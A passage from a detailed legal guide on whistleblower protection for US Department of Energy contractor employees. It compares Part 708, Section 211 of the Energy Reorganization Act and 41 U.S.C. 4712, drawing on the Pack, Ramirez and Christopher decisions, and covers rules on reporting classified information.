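Kiewit's main legal argument was that reporting safety problems could not count as whistleblowing because finding them was Pack's job. Courts had read the Whistleblower Protection Act this way until Congress overruled them in 2012. Kiewit argued that the old cases still bound OHA because DOE had not changed the matching words in Part 708. Martin replied that Part 708 is separate from the Act and that Kiewit could not cite any OHA decision denying protection on this ground. In 2017, a federal court in Ohio had also declined to apply the old cases to Part 708.

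This part of the ruling may matter most to other employees, because under Kiewit's reading safety managers, inspectors and radiation technicians, who are the most likely to find a hazard, would have had the least protection.

Martin also found that the violations Pack described were substantial, because Kiewit appeared to lack whole parts of the programmes that the rules require. By contrast, OHA's guide cites an earlier case in which a 16.25-hour shift in a state with a 16-hour limit was too small a breach to count. Martin accepted that reasonable people might disagree about whether the noise limit takes ear protection into account, but Pack's belief was reasonable, so he did not have to be right.

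Pack relied on timing and his employer's knowledge of the disclosures to show that they contributed to his dismissal. OHA has accepted gaps of up to nine months between a disclosure and a dismissal but has found a year too long. Pack lost his job five months after his first email and less than two weeks after his hotline report.

The decision-maker's knowledge was harder to prove. Michael Rinehart, the president of Kiewit Nuclear Solutions, testified that he had made the decision. He knew of the hotline complaints, but the evidence did not show that he knew who made them. Martin found that he had "constructive knowledge" because he had relied on advice from Brown and others who did know. Otherwise, a company could escape liability by leaving each dismissal to an executive who did not know who had complained.

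Kiewit then had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed Pack anyway. At this stage, OHA weighs the evidence for the employer's stated reason, its motive to retaliate, and how it treated similar employees.

The stated reason was weak. A customer had postponed the roofing job, but Pack had been working on the frame, and that project was still going in February 2026. Clark had to redo the noise sampling after Pack left, and Brown testified that Kiewit had split Pack's work into two positions. Kiewit maintained that Pack had turned down other jobs, but it could show no written offers, and Brown, its main witness on the point, had contradicted his colleagues and the documents.

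The company had created no documents about the decision to dismiss Pack. Its human resources manager testified that this could happen in a lack-of-work dismissal. But she had damaged her credibility by first saying that Pack had not alleged retaliation at the dismissal meeting, then confirming that she had texted Rinehart after the meeting to say that he had.

Largely because of Clark's email about costs, Martin found that Kiewit had a strong financial motive to silence Pack. She treated the third factor as neutral because Kiewit had not shown what happened to other employees who were waiting for the roofing job.

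Pack won only some of his claims. Martin held that Brown's email telling him to stop debating was not retaliation because it had not affected his pay or working conditions. She had dismissed his complaint about the noise results for the same reason. Part 708 lists threats and intimidation as forms of retaliation, but on this reading an angry email or exclusion from information is not enough unless it changes the employee's job.

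Pack had asked for an independent "culture officer" at Kiewit and for those responsible to be removed from safety posts. Martin said OHA could only make him whole, and most of his requests went well beyond that. She gave him 15 days to calculate his back pay and costs, and gave Kiewit another 15 to respond. Both sides also had to argue whether he should get his job back or receive "front pay", which compensates for future lost earnings. She did not order interim reinstatement.

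Pack won 13 months after losing his job, but Martin left the amount of his award to a supplemental order. The 15 days for an appeal would start only when the parties received that order. No such order appears to be public, so it is unclear how much Pack got or whether Kiewit appealed.

### The dispute over "but for"

Kiewit also argued that Martin was using the wrong test. The company said that because Part 708's definition of retaliation contains the words "but for", Pack had to prove that he would have kept his job if he had said nothing, not merely that his disclosures were a contributing factor.

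Martin rejected this in the first footnote of her decision. She wrote that the section on burdens of proof clearly requires the employee to show only a contributing factor, and that OHA has applied that test for decades. In her view, the "but for" question is part of the contractor's burden at the second step.

The history of the rule supports Martin. The 2018 edition of the Code of Federal Regulations defined retaliation as an action taken "as a result of" a disclosure. In 2019 DOE changed this to "but for", yet it did not mention the change in its list of amendments to the definitions, and it said the new rule would have little effect on the burdens on the parties. If DOE had meant to make every employee's case harder to prove, it would presumably have said so. Martin was the contact person named in the 2019 rule, so she was well placed to know what DOE intended, although that does not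 settle what the words mean.

Kiewit's reading has some basis in the text. Under the section on burdens, the employee must show that the disclosure contributed to an "alleged" act of "retaliation". If "retaliation" has its defined meaning there, the "but for" test seems to apply at the first step. The original rule, as quoted by the Department of Energy, avoided this problem by referring instead to a "personnel action", a neutral term for something like a dismissal or demotion. The best answer to Kiewit is probably that the word "alleged" suggests the employee does not have to prove at the first step that the action meets the full definition.

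OHA's guide has added to the confusion. It says complainants must prove that the retaliation would not have happened "but for" their disclosure, the test that Martin refused to apply. Elsewhere it quotes the old definition. An employee who relied on the guide might give up a winnable case.

The choice of test largely determines which side is hurt by missing evidence. Kiewit knew what had happened to the other employees waiting for the roofing job, and Pack did not. If Pack had needed to prove that he would have kept his job, the lack of evidence about those employees would have weakened his case. Under Martin's test, it left Kiewit with less evidence to meet its burden of proof. Martin's ruling is an initial decision, and OHA's director would consider the legal question afresh on appeal. DOE could settle the question by restoring the pre-2019 definition.

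### A complaint that failed

Micheal Ramirez, a radiation technician at Los Alamos National Laboratory, lost a similar case three months later. He had worked since 2020 for Triad National Security, which operates the laboratory, and had been promoted twice. The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals denied his complaint on 4 August, almost 15 months after he filed it (*In the Matter of Micheal Daniel Ramirez*, 2026).

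The dispute began on 10 January 2024, when contamination got through a worker's protective clothing. Ramirez said that a junior technician, James Jones, had panicked while checking the worker, and that their supervisor had told Jones the incident was "our problem" when asked for help. The supervisor arrived about an hour later. A week afterwards, in the same room, contamination reached another worker's hair and nose. Ramirez said he told his managers that the slow response had broken DOE rules and that a proper clean-up would have prevented the second incident.

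Neither manager remembered these conversations as he described them. Jones denied that he had panicked or asked for immediate help. The worker from the first incident testified that he had no concerns about how the technicians handled it. The judge believed Jones and the worker over Ramirez, and found that nobody had asked the supervisor to come immediately.

Ramirez's conduct at the time also counted against his account. He attended the briefing before the second job and stayed throughout, but did not try to stop the work. He then served on the team that reviewed both incidents, and did not complain during the review that the supervisor had been slow to arrive or had left the room contaminated.

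Triad had also received written complaints about Ramirez from his colleagues. On 1 February 2024, Jones told a manager by email that Ramirez swore at him and threatened almost daily to throw people down the stairs. Ramirez denied it, but he had texted a co-worker about telling someone that he would kick them down the stairs if he was in a bad mood. Another technician complained two weeks later.

Some of the evidence favoured Ramirez. His January 2023 review praised a "marked improvement" in how he treated colleagues, and Triad's human resources staff asked whether managers had given him enough chance to change. One of those managers admitted yelling at him. But these facts could not show that he had reported a violation in the first place.

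The main difference between the two cases was the evidence. Pack had put his most important disclosures in dated emails, and Kiewit's managers had answered them in writing. Kiewit had no records to support its claim that there was no work for him, and its witnesses contradicted one another. Ramirez relied on conversations that his managers did not recall, while Triad had emails from his co-workers. An email from Ramirez to his managers after either incident would at least have proved what he reported and when.

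## Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act

Section 211 lets contractor employees take a nuclear safety case to the Department of Labor instead of DOE's tribunal. They can claim damages that Part 708 does not mention, and can move the case to federal court if the Department of Labor has not finished it within a year. But Section 211 covers fewer employers and a narrower range of concerns than Part 708.

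### From power plants to weapons sites

Congress passed the provision in 1978 for the civilian nuclear industry. It protected employees of companies that held or wanted a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, such as power plant operators, and employees of those companies' contractors. It did not mention the contractors that ran DOE's weapons plants and laboratories.

In September 1991 a federal judge in Washington State dismissed *Bricker v. Rockwell Hanford Operations*, ruling that Congress had deliberately left the staff of DOE's private contractors unprotected. The plaintiff, a former employee of Westinghouse Hanford, had reported safety violations at the Hanford site and sued under the provision. According to the Office of Administrative Law Judges' *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), Representative Ron Wyden cited this ruling when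 Congress added DOE contractors in 1992. A press report at the time estimated that tens of thousands of workers at weapons plants would gain protection.

The 1992 amendments also made the provision more useful to everyone it covered:

- Employees got 180 days to file a complaint instead of 30.
- Reports to the employer now clearly counted. Several appeals courts already accepted them, but the Fifth Circuit had not.
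- Employees had to prove only that their report was a "contributing factor" in the employer's action, not a "motivating" one, and employers had to meet the clear and convincing standard.
- An employee who won before a Labor Department judge could return to work without waiting for the Secretary of Labor's final decision. Carolyn Larry, a Detroit Edison employee, had waited nearly five years between the two.

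In 2005 Congress added the right to go to court after a year. It also added DOE to the list of covered employers, but that change has had very little effect so far.

### Which employers the statute covers

A DOE contractor or subcontractor counts as an employer only if DOE indemnifies it, meaning that DOE has agreed under the Price-Anderson Act to cover its liability for a nuclear accident. DOE can do this when the contractor's work poses a risk to the public and no other financial protection under the Atomic Energy Act applies.

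The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the Labor Department agency that investigates these complaints, treats a company that operates a DOE national laboratory as covered. Coverage is less clear for a firm that supplies office software to the same laboratory. The firm's employees may need to find out whether DOE's indemnity extends to their employer.

The statute excludes contractors in the naval reactors programme, which DOE and the Navy run together under Executive Order 12344. OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision* applies the exclusion even to a subcontractor that decommissions naval reactor facilities. Workers in the naval programme would therefore have to use another law, most obviously Section 4712, even if they did the same work as contractor employees whom Section 211 covers.

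Section 211 defines "employee" more broadly than Part 708. The Labor Department's Administrative Review Board, which hears appeals, has included former employees and job applicants. In some circumstances it has also included workers whose daily tasks a covered company controls without employing them. An applicant whom a contractor rejected for reporting a hazard elsewhere might therefore have a claim.

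### Why employees cannot claim against DOE

The federal government is immune from claims for money unless Congress has clearly agreed to them. In 2021 the Fourth Circuit held that Section 211 contains no such agreement. The case concerned Michael Peck, a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who had raised safety concerns about a California power plant and later failed to get two promotions.

Wilkinson (2021), in *Michael Peck v. U.S. Department of Labor*, accepted that the commission was an "employer" and had to obey the ban on retaliation. But the statute's remedy provisions mostly refer to a "person" who commits a violation, and that word does not normally include the government. Peck therefore could not enforce the commission's duty through Section 211. DOE appears next to the commission in the list of employers, so the same reasoning seems to apply to DOE.

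The Labor Department has already treated DOE as immune in a case brought by Philip Borris, who had worked for several cleanup contractors in Ohio and Kentucky. Borris alleged that DOE conspired with its contractors to keep him off its sites because he had reported health and safety problems, and that one company withdrew a job offer at DOE's request. That company settled. OSHA and then a Labor Department judge dismissed his claim against DOE because of its immunity, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Ohio in *Borris v. United States Department of Energy*.

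Borris appealed to the Administrative Review Board, which closed the appeal in September 2025 without ruling on immunity, because he had moved the claim to federal court. A court may still decide the question. For now, if DOE officials press a contractor to get rid of an employee, Section 211 gives that employee a claim only against the contractor.

### The six protected acts

The U.S. Code's *Employee protection*, which contains the text of Section 211, protects an employee for:

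- telling the employer about an alleged violation of the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act
- refusing to do something that either Act makes unlawful, after explaining the problem to the employer
- testifying about either Act before Congress or in a federal or state proceeding
- starting a proceeding under either Act, or being about to start one
- testifying in such a proceeding, or being about to
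- helping with such a proceeding or with "any other action to carry out the purposes" of either Act

All six protected activities must relate to the Energy Reorganization Act or the Atomic Energy Act, so working for a covered employer is not enough. An accountant at a weapons laboratory who reports false timesheets would probably have a claim only under Part 708.

Section 211 can cover ordinary workplace safety complaints at DOE sites. OSHA's guide gives the example of an employee who complains about electrical cords across an office floor. The complaint falls under Section 211 at a DOE laboratory because of DOE's worker safety rule, Part 851, but under a different law at a medical research centre licensed by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By that reasoning, Addam Pack's reports about respirators and noise at the Idaho site would probably have qualified, provided that DOE indemnified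 his employer.

A judge might interpret the protection more narrowly than OSHA, whose guide is not binding. Some decisions require a concern to relate to nuclear safety "definitively and specifically", particularly when an employee relies on the last of the six acts. The employee does not have to name the rule the employer broke but must say enough for the employer to investigate. OSHA thinks a janitor who refuses to enter part of a power plant and will say only that "it just isn't safe" is probably not protected. A technician who wrote a report about a ladder left in a high-radiation area was protected, even though a colleague had noticed the ladder first.

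Section 211 also protects reports to more people than Part 708 does. OSHA accepts that giving the news media information about a nuclear hazard can be protected if it could lead to an official investigation. It cites a 2002 decision in a case against the University of California, which then ran Los Alamos. An employee who has spoken only to a newspaper may therefore have a claim under Section 211 but has none under Part 708.

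As under Part 708, the employee's belief must be reasonable but need not be correct. OSHA takes training into account and may expect more of an experienced safety engineer than of a junior technician. It also expects employees to reconsider when they get new information. In one of its examples, a worker refuses to continue a dusty job without a mask, and a foreman then tests the air and finds no contamination. A worker who still refuses loses protection unless there are good grounds for doubting the test.

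Section 211 excludes only employees who deliberately break nuclear law without direction from their employer. The technician who falsified readings on a manager's orders and later confessed would therefore be safer under Section 211 than under Part 708, which might exclude them.

### Filing a complaint

An employee can file a complaint with OSHA by telephone or in writing, in any language. The employee must file within 180 days of the retaliation, and trying to resolve the dispute inside the company does not normally extend this deadline.

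Global Nuclear Fuel-Americas dismissed Gregory Hanna in 2017. He pursued internal appeals and filed with OSHA after the deadline. He argued that the company had led him to believe he might keep his job, and cited a Board decision that excused late filing even where the employer had misled the employee innocently. The Fourth Circuit rejected this argument in *Gregory Hanna v. United States Department of Labor* (2025) because its precedent requires evidence that the employer meant to deceive or coerce the employee, or offered continued employment in exchange for not filing. That precedent also governs appeals from South Carolina, where the Savannah River Site is. In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), Hanna's lawyers at The Employment Law Group asked the Supreme Court to take the case.

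Before investigating, OSHA checks whether the complaint, together with any interview, alleges four things:

- the employee did something that Section 211 protects
- the employer knew or suspected it
- the employer then took action against the employee
- the circumstances suggest that the protected act contributed to the employer's action

OSHA must dismiss a complaint that does not meet this threshold. It must also end the investigation if the employer has clear and convincing evidence that its decision would have been no different without the protected act. The employee can challenge a dismissal before an administrative law judge.

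If OSHA investigates and finds for the employee, it can order reinstatement, back pay, compensatory damages and legal fees. But either side has 30 days to object, and an objection suspends the order. A judge then hears the case from the beginning. OSHA does not usually take part, and its evidence does not automatically go to the judge, so the employee has to be ready to prove the case again.

If the judge rules for the employee, the Labor Department must order reinstatement and back pay while any appeal continues, but it cannot order damages until the appeal ends. Part 708 guarantees neither reinstatement nor back pay at that stage. The losing side can ask the Administrative Review Board to hear an appeal, and can then go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the final order.

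Section 211 forbids DOE to delay action on a substantial safety hazard because a retaliation complaint is pending. DOE also cannot treat a finding of no retaliation as evidence that the hazard does not exist.

### How long cases take

The Labor Department misses the statute's deadlines by a wide margin. The figures below cover all the whistleblower laws it enforces, not only Section 211.

| Stage | Deadline in Section 211 | Recent figures |
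|---|---|---|
| OSHA investigation | 30 days after filing | Pending cases were 151 days old on average in fiscal year 2025 |
| Administrative law judge | The department's order is due 90 days after filing | Median of about seven to nine months from the judge's appointment to the end of the case |
| Administrative Review Board | No separate deadline | No overall figure; Borris's appeal was still undecided 15 months after the judge's ruling |

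The first figure comes from OSHA's budget request for fiscal year 2027 and is down from 187 days the year before. It measures the age of unfinished cases, so it is only a rough guide to how long an investigation takes. The second comes from the Office of Administrative Law Judges' *OALJ Quarterly Reporting FY26 QT1* and probably includes many cases that settled or ended early. The same report counts 15 whistleblower cases still awaiting a judge's decision more than a year after the record closed, up from five a year earlier.

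If an investigation takes five months and the judge takes eight, the complaint is 13 months old before any appeal, so an employee whose case gets that far will often have the option of going to court. Some cases take far longer. In *Franchini v. Argonne National Laboratory* (2015), the Administrative Review Board sent a claim against a DOE laboratory back for further proceedings about six years after the claim had reached the judges' office. In a case against Computer Sciences Corporation, a judge ruled for Kirtley Clem and Matthew Spencer, the Board overturned the decision, the judge ruled for them again, and the Board then upheld their award of damages.

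Few employees win Section 211 complaints at OSHA. The agency's figures for fiscal years 2018 to 2023, which cover commercial plants as well as DOE sites, show 159 outcomes. OSHA found for the employee in two, dismissed 91 and recorded 43 settlements. Employees withdrew 17 complaints and took six to court. An employee can still win later before a judge, but the figures suggest that a settlement is the most realistic success at the OSHA stage.

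Employees also file fewer complaints than they once did. OSHA took on nine to 31 Section 211 cases a year in that period. *Cases Received*, an earlier set of figures, lists 23 to 53 a year for fiscal years 2005 to 2011. The numbers alone cannot show whether retaliation has become rarer or employees have lost confidence in the process.

OSHA's budget request proposes moving responsibility for Section 211 and 23 other whistleblower laws, along with 38 of the whistleblower programme's 114 posts, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. OSHA says enforcing other laws has slowed its work on ordinary workplace safety complaints.

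The Labor Department's judges also face a constitutional challenge. Bloomberg Law's *Labor Department Blocked From Adjudicating Whistleblower Case* (2025) reported that a federal judge in Texas had halted a complaint against the gas company Kinder Morgan. The judge thought the company would probably succeed in arguing that the law unconstitutionally protects the department's judges from removal by the president. The department's judges also hear Section 211 cases, so a DOE contractor could try the same argument.

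### Moving to federal court

If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within a year, the employee can sue in federal district court, unless the employee caused the delay in bad faith. The court considers the evidence itself instead of reviewing the department's work. In Walter Tamosaitis's case from Hanford, the Ninth Circuit held that an employee seeking money damages can have a jury trial.

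An employee has to file a complaint with OSHA before suing. Borris added his Section 211 claim to a lawsuit two weeks before he filed with OSHA, and the Ohio court doubted that it had the power to hear the claim. It put the whole lawsuit on hold, including claims under other laws, until the Labor Department had finished with the Section 211 claim.

### Causation and *Murray v. UBS*

The most important recent decision on causation involves the financial industry. Trevor Murray, an analyst at the bank UBS, said the bank had dismissed him for reporting pressure to skew his research. A jury found for him under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees who report fraud at public companies. The Second Circuit overturned the verdict because the trial judge had not required the jury to find that UBS intended to retaliate. In February 2024 the Supreme Court unanimously reversed that ruling,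 holding that Murray had to prove that his report contributed to his dismissal, but not that UBS acted out of hostility.

Suppose a manager takes a technician off a tank-cleaning job because her leak reports have made the client nervous. Under *Murray*, the technician meets her burden because the reports contributed to the decision, even though the manager bears her no ill will.

It is unclear whether any court has applied *Murray* to Section 211, but there are good reasons to expect that one would. Section 211 and the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which *Murray* interpreted, both forbid an employer to discriminate "because" of a protected act, and both use the contributing-factor test followed by the clear and convincing standard. OSHA's guide defines a contributing factor as anything that "in any way affects the outcome" of the decision, and does not mention hostility.

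After *Murray*, an employee must still show that the report actually played a part in the employer's decision. In 2025 the Second Circuit ordered a new trial because the judge had told the jury that a factor that merely "tended to" affect the decision was enough.

The employer can still win at the second step, and an older Section 211 case shows what it has to prove. James Speegle, a contractor at a nuclear plant, objected to Stone & Webster's use of apprentices to apply protective paint. The company dismissed him in 2004 after his obscene outburst at a meeting.

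According to The Employment Law Group, a law firm, the Administrative Review Board held that the company had to show that it would have dismissed Speegle without his complaints, not simply that it could have. The judge had to disregard the complaints and the facts logically connected to them, including the anger the dispute had caused. Speegle still eventually lost, according to the firm's *ARB Affirms Dismissal of Standard-Setting Case*.

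### Choosing between Section 211 and Part 708

| | Section 211 | Part 708 |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 180 days, which an internal appeal does not normally pause | 90 days, which pause during a company grievance |
| Subject | Nuclear law and, in OSHA's view, worker safety at DOE sites | Substantial violations of any law, serious dangers, fraud, gross waste and mismanagement |
| Compensatory damages | Yes | Not listed |
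| First judge | Department of Labor | DOE's Office of Hearings and Appeals |
| New trial in federal court | Yes, after a year without a final decision | No equivalent right |

A lawyer would usually prefer Section 211 for an employee with a clear nuclear safety concern and serious losses beyond wages, such as a ruined reputation or a stress-related illness. Compensatory damages can cover these losses, and the possibility of a jury trial gives the contractor a reason to settle. Section 211 is also the better choice for someone who is a job applicant, has spoken only to the press, or has missed the 90-day deadline.

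Part 708 suits an employee who has reported fraud or mismanagement, or whose employer DOE does not indemnify. It may also suit someone who mainly wants their job back. The Part 708 decisions in Pack and Ramirez took 11 to 15 months from filing. By then, a Section 211 claim might only just be ready to move to court.

An employee can switch from DOE to the Labor Department more easily than the other way round. OSHA can accept a complaint that is already before DOE, although it may wait briefly if DOE is investigating or the parties are negotiating. Part 708's bar on pursuing two remedies at once normally prevents an employee from switching from OSHA to DOE, unless OSHA lacks jurisdiction. A lawyer who is unsure whether DOE indemnifies the employer should therefore file with OSHA within the first 90 days, while there is still time to return to Part 708.

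Waiting for the outcome of a company grievance can also cause an employee to miss the 180-day deadline under Section 211, because a grievance pauses the Part 708 deadline but not this one. If an employee files a grievance 30 days after a dismissal and waits the full 150 days for an answer, the Section 211 deadline expires that same day.

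## The Inspector General's route and disclosures of classified information

An employee who has missed the deadlines for Part 708 and Section 211 may still be able to use Section 4712, which allows complaints up to three years after the retaliation. In principle it is also quicker than Section 211, because the employee can usually go to federal court after seven months. But in a case that DOE decided in September 2026, the Inspector General had taken more than six years to investigate.

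Employees who handle classified information have to be more careful than others about where they report concerns, because they can lose both their legal protection and their jobs if they disclose that information to the wrong person.

### What Section 4712 protects

Congress passed Section 4712 in 2013 as a four-year trial and made it permanent in 2016. According to the U.S. Code's *Title 41*, it protects staff of contractors, subcontractors and grantees who have reasonable grounds to think that they are reporting:

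- a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety
- gross waste of federal money
- gross mismanagement or abuse of authority in connection with a federal contract or grant
- a violation of a law, rule or regulation that applies to such a contract or grant

Unlike Part 708, Section 4712 does not require a violation to be "substantial", but it also does not cover danger to employees. A technician who finds a dead air monitor at a remote site would therefore do better to report it as a breach of DOE's radiation protection rules than as a danger to the public.

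The employee must report to one of these recipients:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an Inspector General
- the Government Accountability Office
- a federal employee who oversees or manages the contract at the relevant agency
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
- a manager or other employee of the contractor who is responsible for investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

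A report to "the employer" is enough under Part 708, but telling a coworker would not count under Section 4712. Telling the staff of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board probably would not count either, since they do not manage DOE's contracts. Section 4712 also does not protect reports to journalists or give employees a right to refuse dangerous work.

Under Section 4712, a contractor cannot excuse retaliation by showing that a federal official asked for it, unless the official had the authority to order the action and left the contractor no choice. Since 2022 the agency has also been able to consider disciplining the official. Philip Borris alleged that DOE had pressed its contractors to keep him off its sites. Someone in his position would still have a claim only against the contractor under Section 4712, but DOE's pressure alone would not excuse the contractor.

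Employees cannot waive their rights under Section 4712 through "any agreement, policy, form, or condition of employment". Read literally, this wording would cover a severance agreement like the one Kiewit offered Addam Pack, although a court might treat the settlement of an existing dispute differently.

### How the Inspector General and OHA handle a complaint

The employee files a complaint with the Inspector General, who must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, does not allege prohibited retaliation, or concerns a matter already addressed in another proceeding the employee brought. The Inspector General has 180 days to report and can take up to 180 more if the employee agrees.

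Section 4712 offers more privacy than Part 708, under which DOE sends the signed complaint to the employer. The Inspector General can disclose information about the employee only if the employee consents, another law requires it, or disclosure is necessary for the investigation. The last exception probably applies often, because it is hard to ask a company why it dismissed someone without naming the person.

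The agency head then has 30 days to grant or deny relief. At DOE, OHA's director makes this decision and can order the contractor to reinstate the employee, pay compensatory damages (including back pay), and cover reasonable legal costs. Anyone harmed by the order has 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it, but the order stays in force unless the court suspends it.

If the director denies relief, or has not decided within 210 days of the complaint, the employee can sue the contractor in federal district court. An employee who agreed to give the Inspector General more time must wait until 30 days after the extension ends. The employee must sue within two years of gaining the right to do so. The court considers the case afresh, and either side can ask for a jury. The court can admit the Inspector General's findings and an order denying relief as evidence.

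### Stephen Christopher's reports about destroyed records

TFE, a subcontractor, managed records at the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, DOE's underground nuclear waste repository in New Mexico. On 1 October 2019 it hired Stephen Christopher as deputy manager of this work, with six months' probation. His supervisor, Jacqueline Downard, already suspected that the records programme broke federal rules.

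The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the Matter of Stephen Christopher* (2026) reports that a long-serving records specialist had been approving the destruction of records. The rules required a federal employee or an authorised contractor employee to witness the destruction, and the specialist could not show that DOE had ever authorised anyone at the site. Christopher set this out in an email on 21 October, copied to TFE's president, Doug Heal, who later agreed that there was no evidence of authorisation.

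Christopher contacted the Inspector General's hotline on 17 December and the National Archives nine days later. On 8 January 2020 he told Heal and TFE's human resources manager by email that he had done so. TFE put him on leave the next day and dismissed him on 24 January.

His complaint prompted DOE to inspect the records programme. The inspectors arrived on 3 February, and TFE dismissed Downard the next day. The inspectors confirmed that records had been destroyed without authorisation and found that the site still held more than 5,000 permanent records that should have gone to the National Archives.

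Christopher claimed four protected disclosures, and OHA accepted two of them, the October email and the complaint to the Inspector General. It rejected his claim that he had warned a DOE official at a meeting on 10 October. The official did not remember a warning, and Downard's account of the meeting was much broader than Christopher's. Christopher also conceded that he had not explained how the specialist's conduct broke the rules.

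The fourth disclosure concerned employees who recorded their own extra hours and took time off in return. The Inspector General thought this report was protected, but OHA disagreed because Christopher had not identified a rule that the practice broke and had only guessed at the number of hours involved. TFE also had a fixed-price contract, so it was unclear whether DOE would bear any of the cost.

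Heal said he had stepped aside and left the dismissal to TFE's two other board members. But they had relied on an internal investigation of Christopher's conduct, in which Heal had given evidence and the human resources manager had helped judge which witnesses were credible. Because Heal and the manager knew of Christopher's disclosures, OHA found that the board members had constructive knowledge, as Judge Martin had found of Kiewit's president in Pack's case.

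### Why TFE's evidence of misconduct was not enough

TFE had better evidence against Christopher than Kiewit had against Pack. On 12 November 2019, a month before Christopher contacted the Inspector General, six employees complained about him, Downard and TFE's management. The internal investigation concluded that he and Downard had told staff to spy on one another and tried to make some employees' work so difficult that they would quit. OHA accepted that Christopher's behaviour justified discipline.

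TFE still had to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed Christopher even if he had made no disclosures. Heal told investigators that employees typically got two verbal and two written warnings before being dismissed. TFE's only record of counselling Christopher was an undated document listing three meetings in October. At those meetings, managers told him to go through the same series of warnings before disciplining the records specialist. TFE kept the specialist until the summer of 2020, despite years of complaints about his performance.

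TFE had also dismissed Christopher before its investigation was complete. The final report relied partly on a witness statement dated 20 February, almost four weeks after he had left. Heal gave the Inspector General inconsistent explanations, saying both that he had thought the investigation might clear Christopher and that he had been ready to dismiss him in November.

The DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals (OHA) found that TFE had a strong motive to retaliate. TFE's only job on the contract was managing records, and Christopher had told DOE that TFE was doing it badly. His dismissal also meant he was not there to speak to the inspectors. OHA had already found that TFE retaliated against Downard for similar disclosures.

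OHA based this decision on the Inspector General's file and written arguments, without the live hearing that a Part 708 complainant gets. This suited Christopher because the file included Heal's contradictory interview. An employee who needs cross-examination to expose a manager's contradictions might prefer Part 708 or wait for the right to sue.

### What Christopher received

OHA ordered TFE to pay $185,819 by 5 October 2026. The total consisted of $111,271 for lost pay and paid time off, $30,172 in interest and $44,376 in legal fees. Christopher had asked for much more, including about $323,000 in back pay.

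He did not get his job back. In 2022 prosecutors charged him with attempting to defraud his next employer, a public airport in Roswell, by submitting false invoices. He pleaded no contest and received probation. OHA decided that TFE could not reasonably trust him with sensitive records about nuclear waste. It also ended his back pay when he resigned from the airport, because he had caused his later loss of income himself. He did not receive front pay, because he now earns more than he did at TFE.

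OHA awarded nothing for emotional distress because the only evidence was a statement from Christopher and another from Downard. It has made such awards before, but it expects proof of the distress and its severity. Medical records or testimony about the effects of the dismissal might have helped.

### Six years of waiting

Christopher's lawyer added the dismissal to his complaint on 24 February 2020. The deadlines below are counted from that date, which gives the Inspector General the most time.

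| Step | Deadline without an extension | Deadline with the longest extension | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspector General reports | 22 August 2020 | 18 February 2021 | 23 June 2026 |
| Right to sue begins | 21 September 2020 | 20 March 2021 | OHA mentioned no lawsuit |
| Right to sue ends | September 2022 | March 2023 | OHA mentioned no lawsuit |
| OHA decides | 30 days after receiving the report | 30 days after receiving the report | 3 September 2026, 72 days after the report |

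The Inspector General was more than five years late, even with the longest possible extension. OHA missed its deadline by about six weeks, partly because it asked both sides for written arguments and then let TFE answer Christopher's requests for relief.

OHA gave no reason for the Inspector General's delay. The pandemic may have slowed the investigation in 2020, but it is unlikely to explain the delay in later years. The recent fall in the Inspector General's staff came too late to explain most of the delay. The case also does not appear unusually complicated, since Christopher worked at TFE for less than four months and emails recorded many of the important events.

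If an Inspector General reports late, section 4712 gives the employee two years to sue but does not penalise the Inspector General. Christopher's right to sue had apparently expired more than three years before the Inspector General reported. If OHA had then ruled against him, he could have asked an appeals court to review its order. To get a jury trial, he would have had to argue that the late refusal gave him a new right to sue, which the statute does not clearly provide.

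The delay probably affected his remedy as well. If DOE had met its deadlines, OHA would have considered reinstatement before the fraud charge existed. An employee who files under Section 4712 should note when the right to sue begins and decide well before that right expires whether to keep waiting.

### Contracts without the protection

Section 4712 did not automatically cover contracts that DOE had signed before July 2013. DOE had to make its "best efforts" to add the protection whenever it made a major change to one of them, but could add it only if the contractor agreed.

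According to the DOE Office of Inspector General's *Department of Energy's Incorporation of 41 U.S.C. 4712 Enhanced Whistleblower Protections* (2019), 30 of DOE's largest contracts were worth about $386 billion in total, and 28 of them included the necessary clause. The two exceptions were with Bechtel National, which is building a waste treatment plant at Hanford, and URS-CH2M Oak Ridge, which was cleaning up DOE's site in Tennessee. Both companies had refused the clause, arguing among other things that it was mandatory only for new contracts, that their employees already had whistleblower protection, and that the clause might add costs.

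The result is good for DOE's largest contracts, but the review did not cover the many smaller ones. The two refusals also affected thousands of employees, who could still file under Part 708 but had only 90 days to do so, rather than the three years allowed for a complaint to the Inspector General. DOE has since awarded a new cleanup contract at Oak Ridge, which should include the clause, Federal Acquisition Regulation 52.203-17. It is unclear whether Bechtel has accepted the clause. An employee on an old contract should check for it before the 90 days pass.

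### Reporting classified information

Section 708.4(d) of Part 708 excludes a complaint when the employee "improperly disclosed" classified or sensitive information "in the course of a covered disclosure or participation" (quoted in the DOE Office of Hearings and Appeals' *In the matter of James E. Doyle*, 2014).

An engineer who finds a dangerous flaw in a weapons component and sends the classified drawing to a DOE manager by ordinary email could lose the protection of Part 708. The manager is a permitted recipient and the danger may be real, but sending the drawing that way breaks the rules for handling classified information. The engineer could instead tell the manager that there is a serious safety problem, leave out the classified details, and ask for a secure way to explain them.

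Section 4712 creates no new right to disclose classified information. It also does not apply to the intelligence agencies, which include DOE's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence. Section 4712 does not protect employees of these agencies' contractors for disclosures that concern the agency's activities or draw on information discovered during work for the agency. A separate statute, 50 U.S.C. 3234, protects these employees.

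For classified information about DOE's defence work, Congress passed a specific law in 1999. The U.S. Code formerly listed it as 50 U.S.C. 2702, and in December 2025 Congress moved it to 10 U.S.C. 6242 without changing the protection. It covers employees of DOE and its contractors who are "engaged in the defense activities of the Department". Under the U.S. Code's *Whistleblower protection program*, they can report to:

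- a member of a congressional committee with primary responsibility for overseeing the relevant agency
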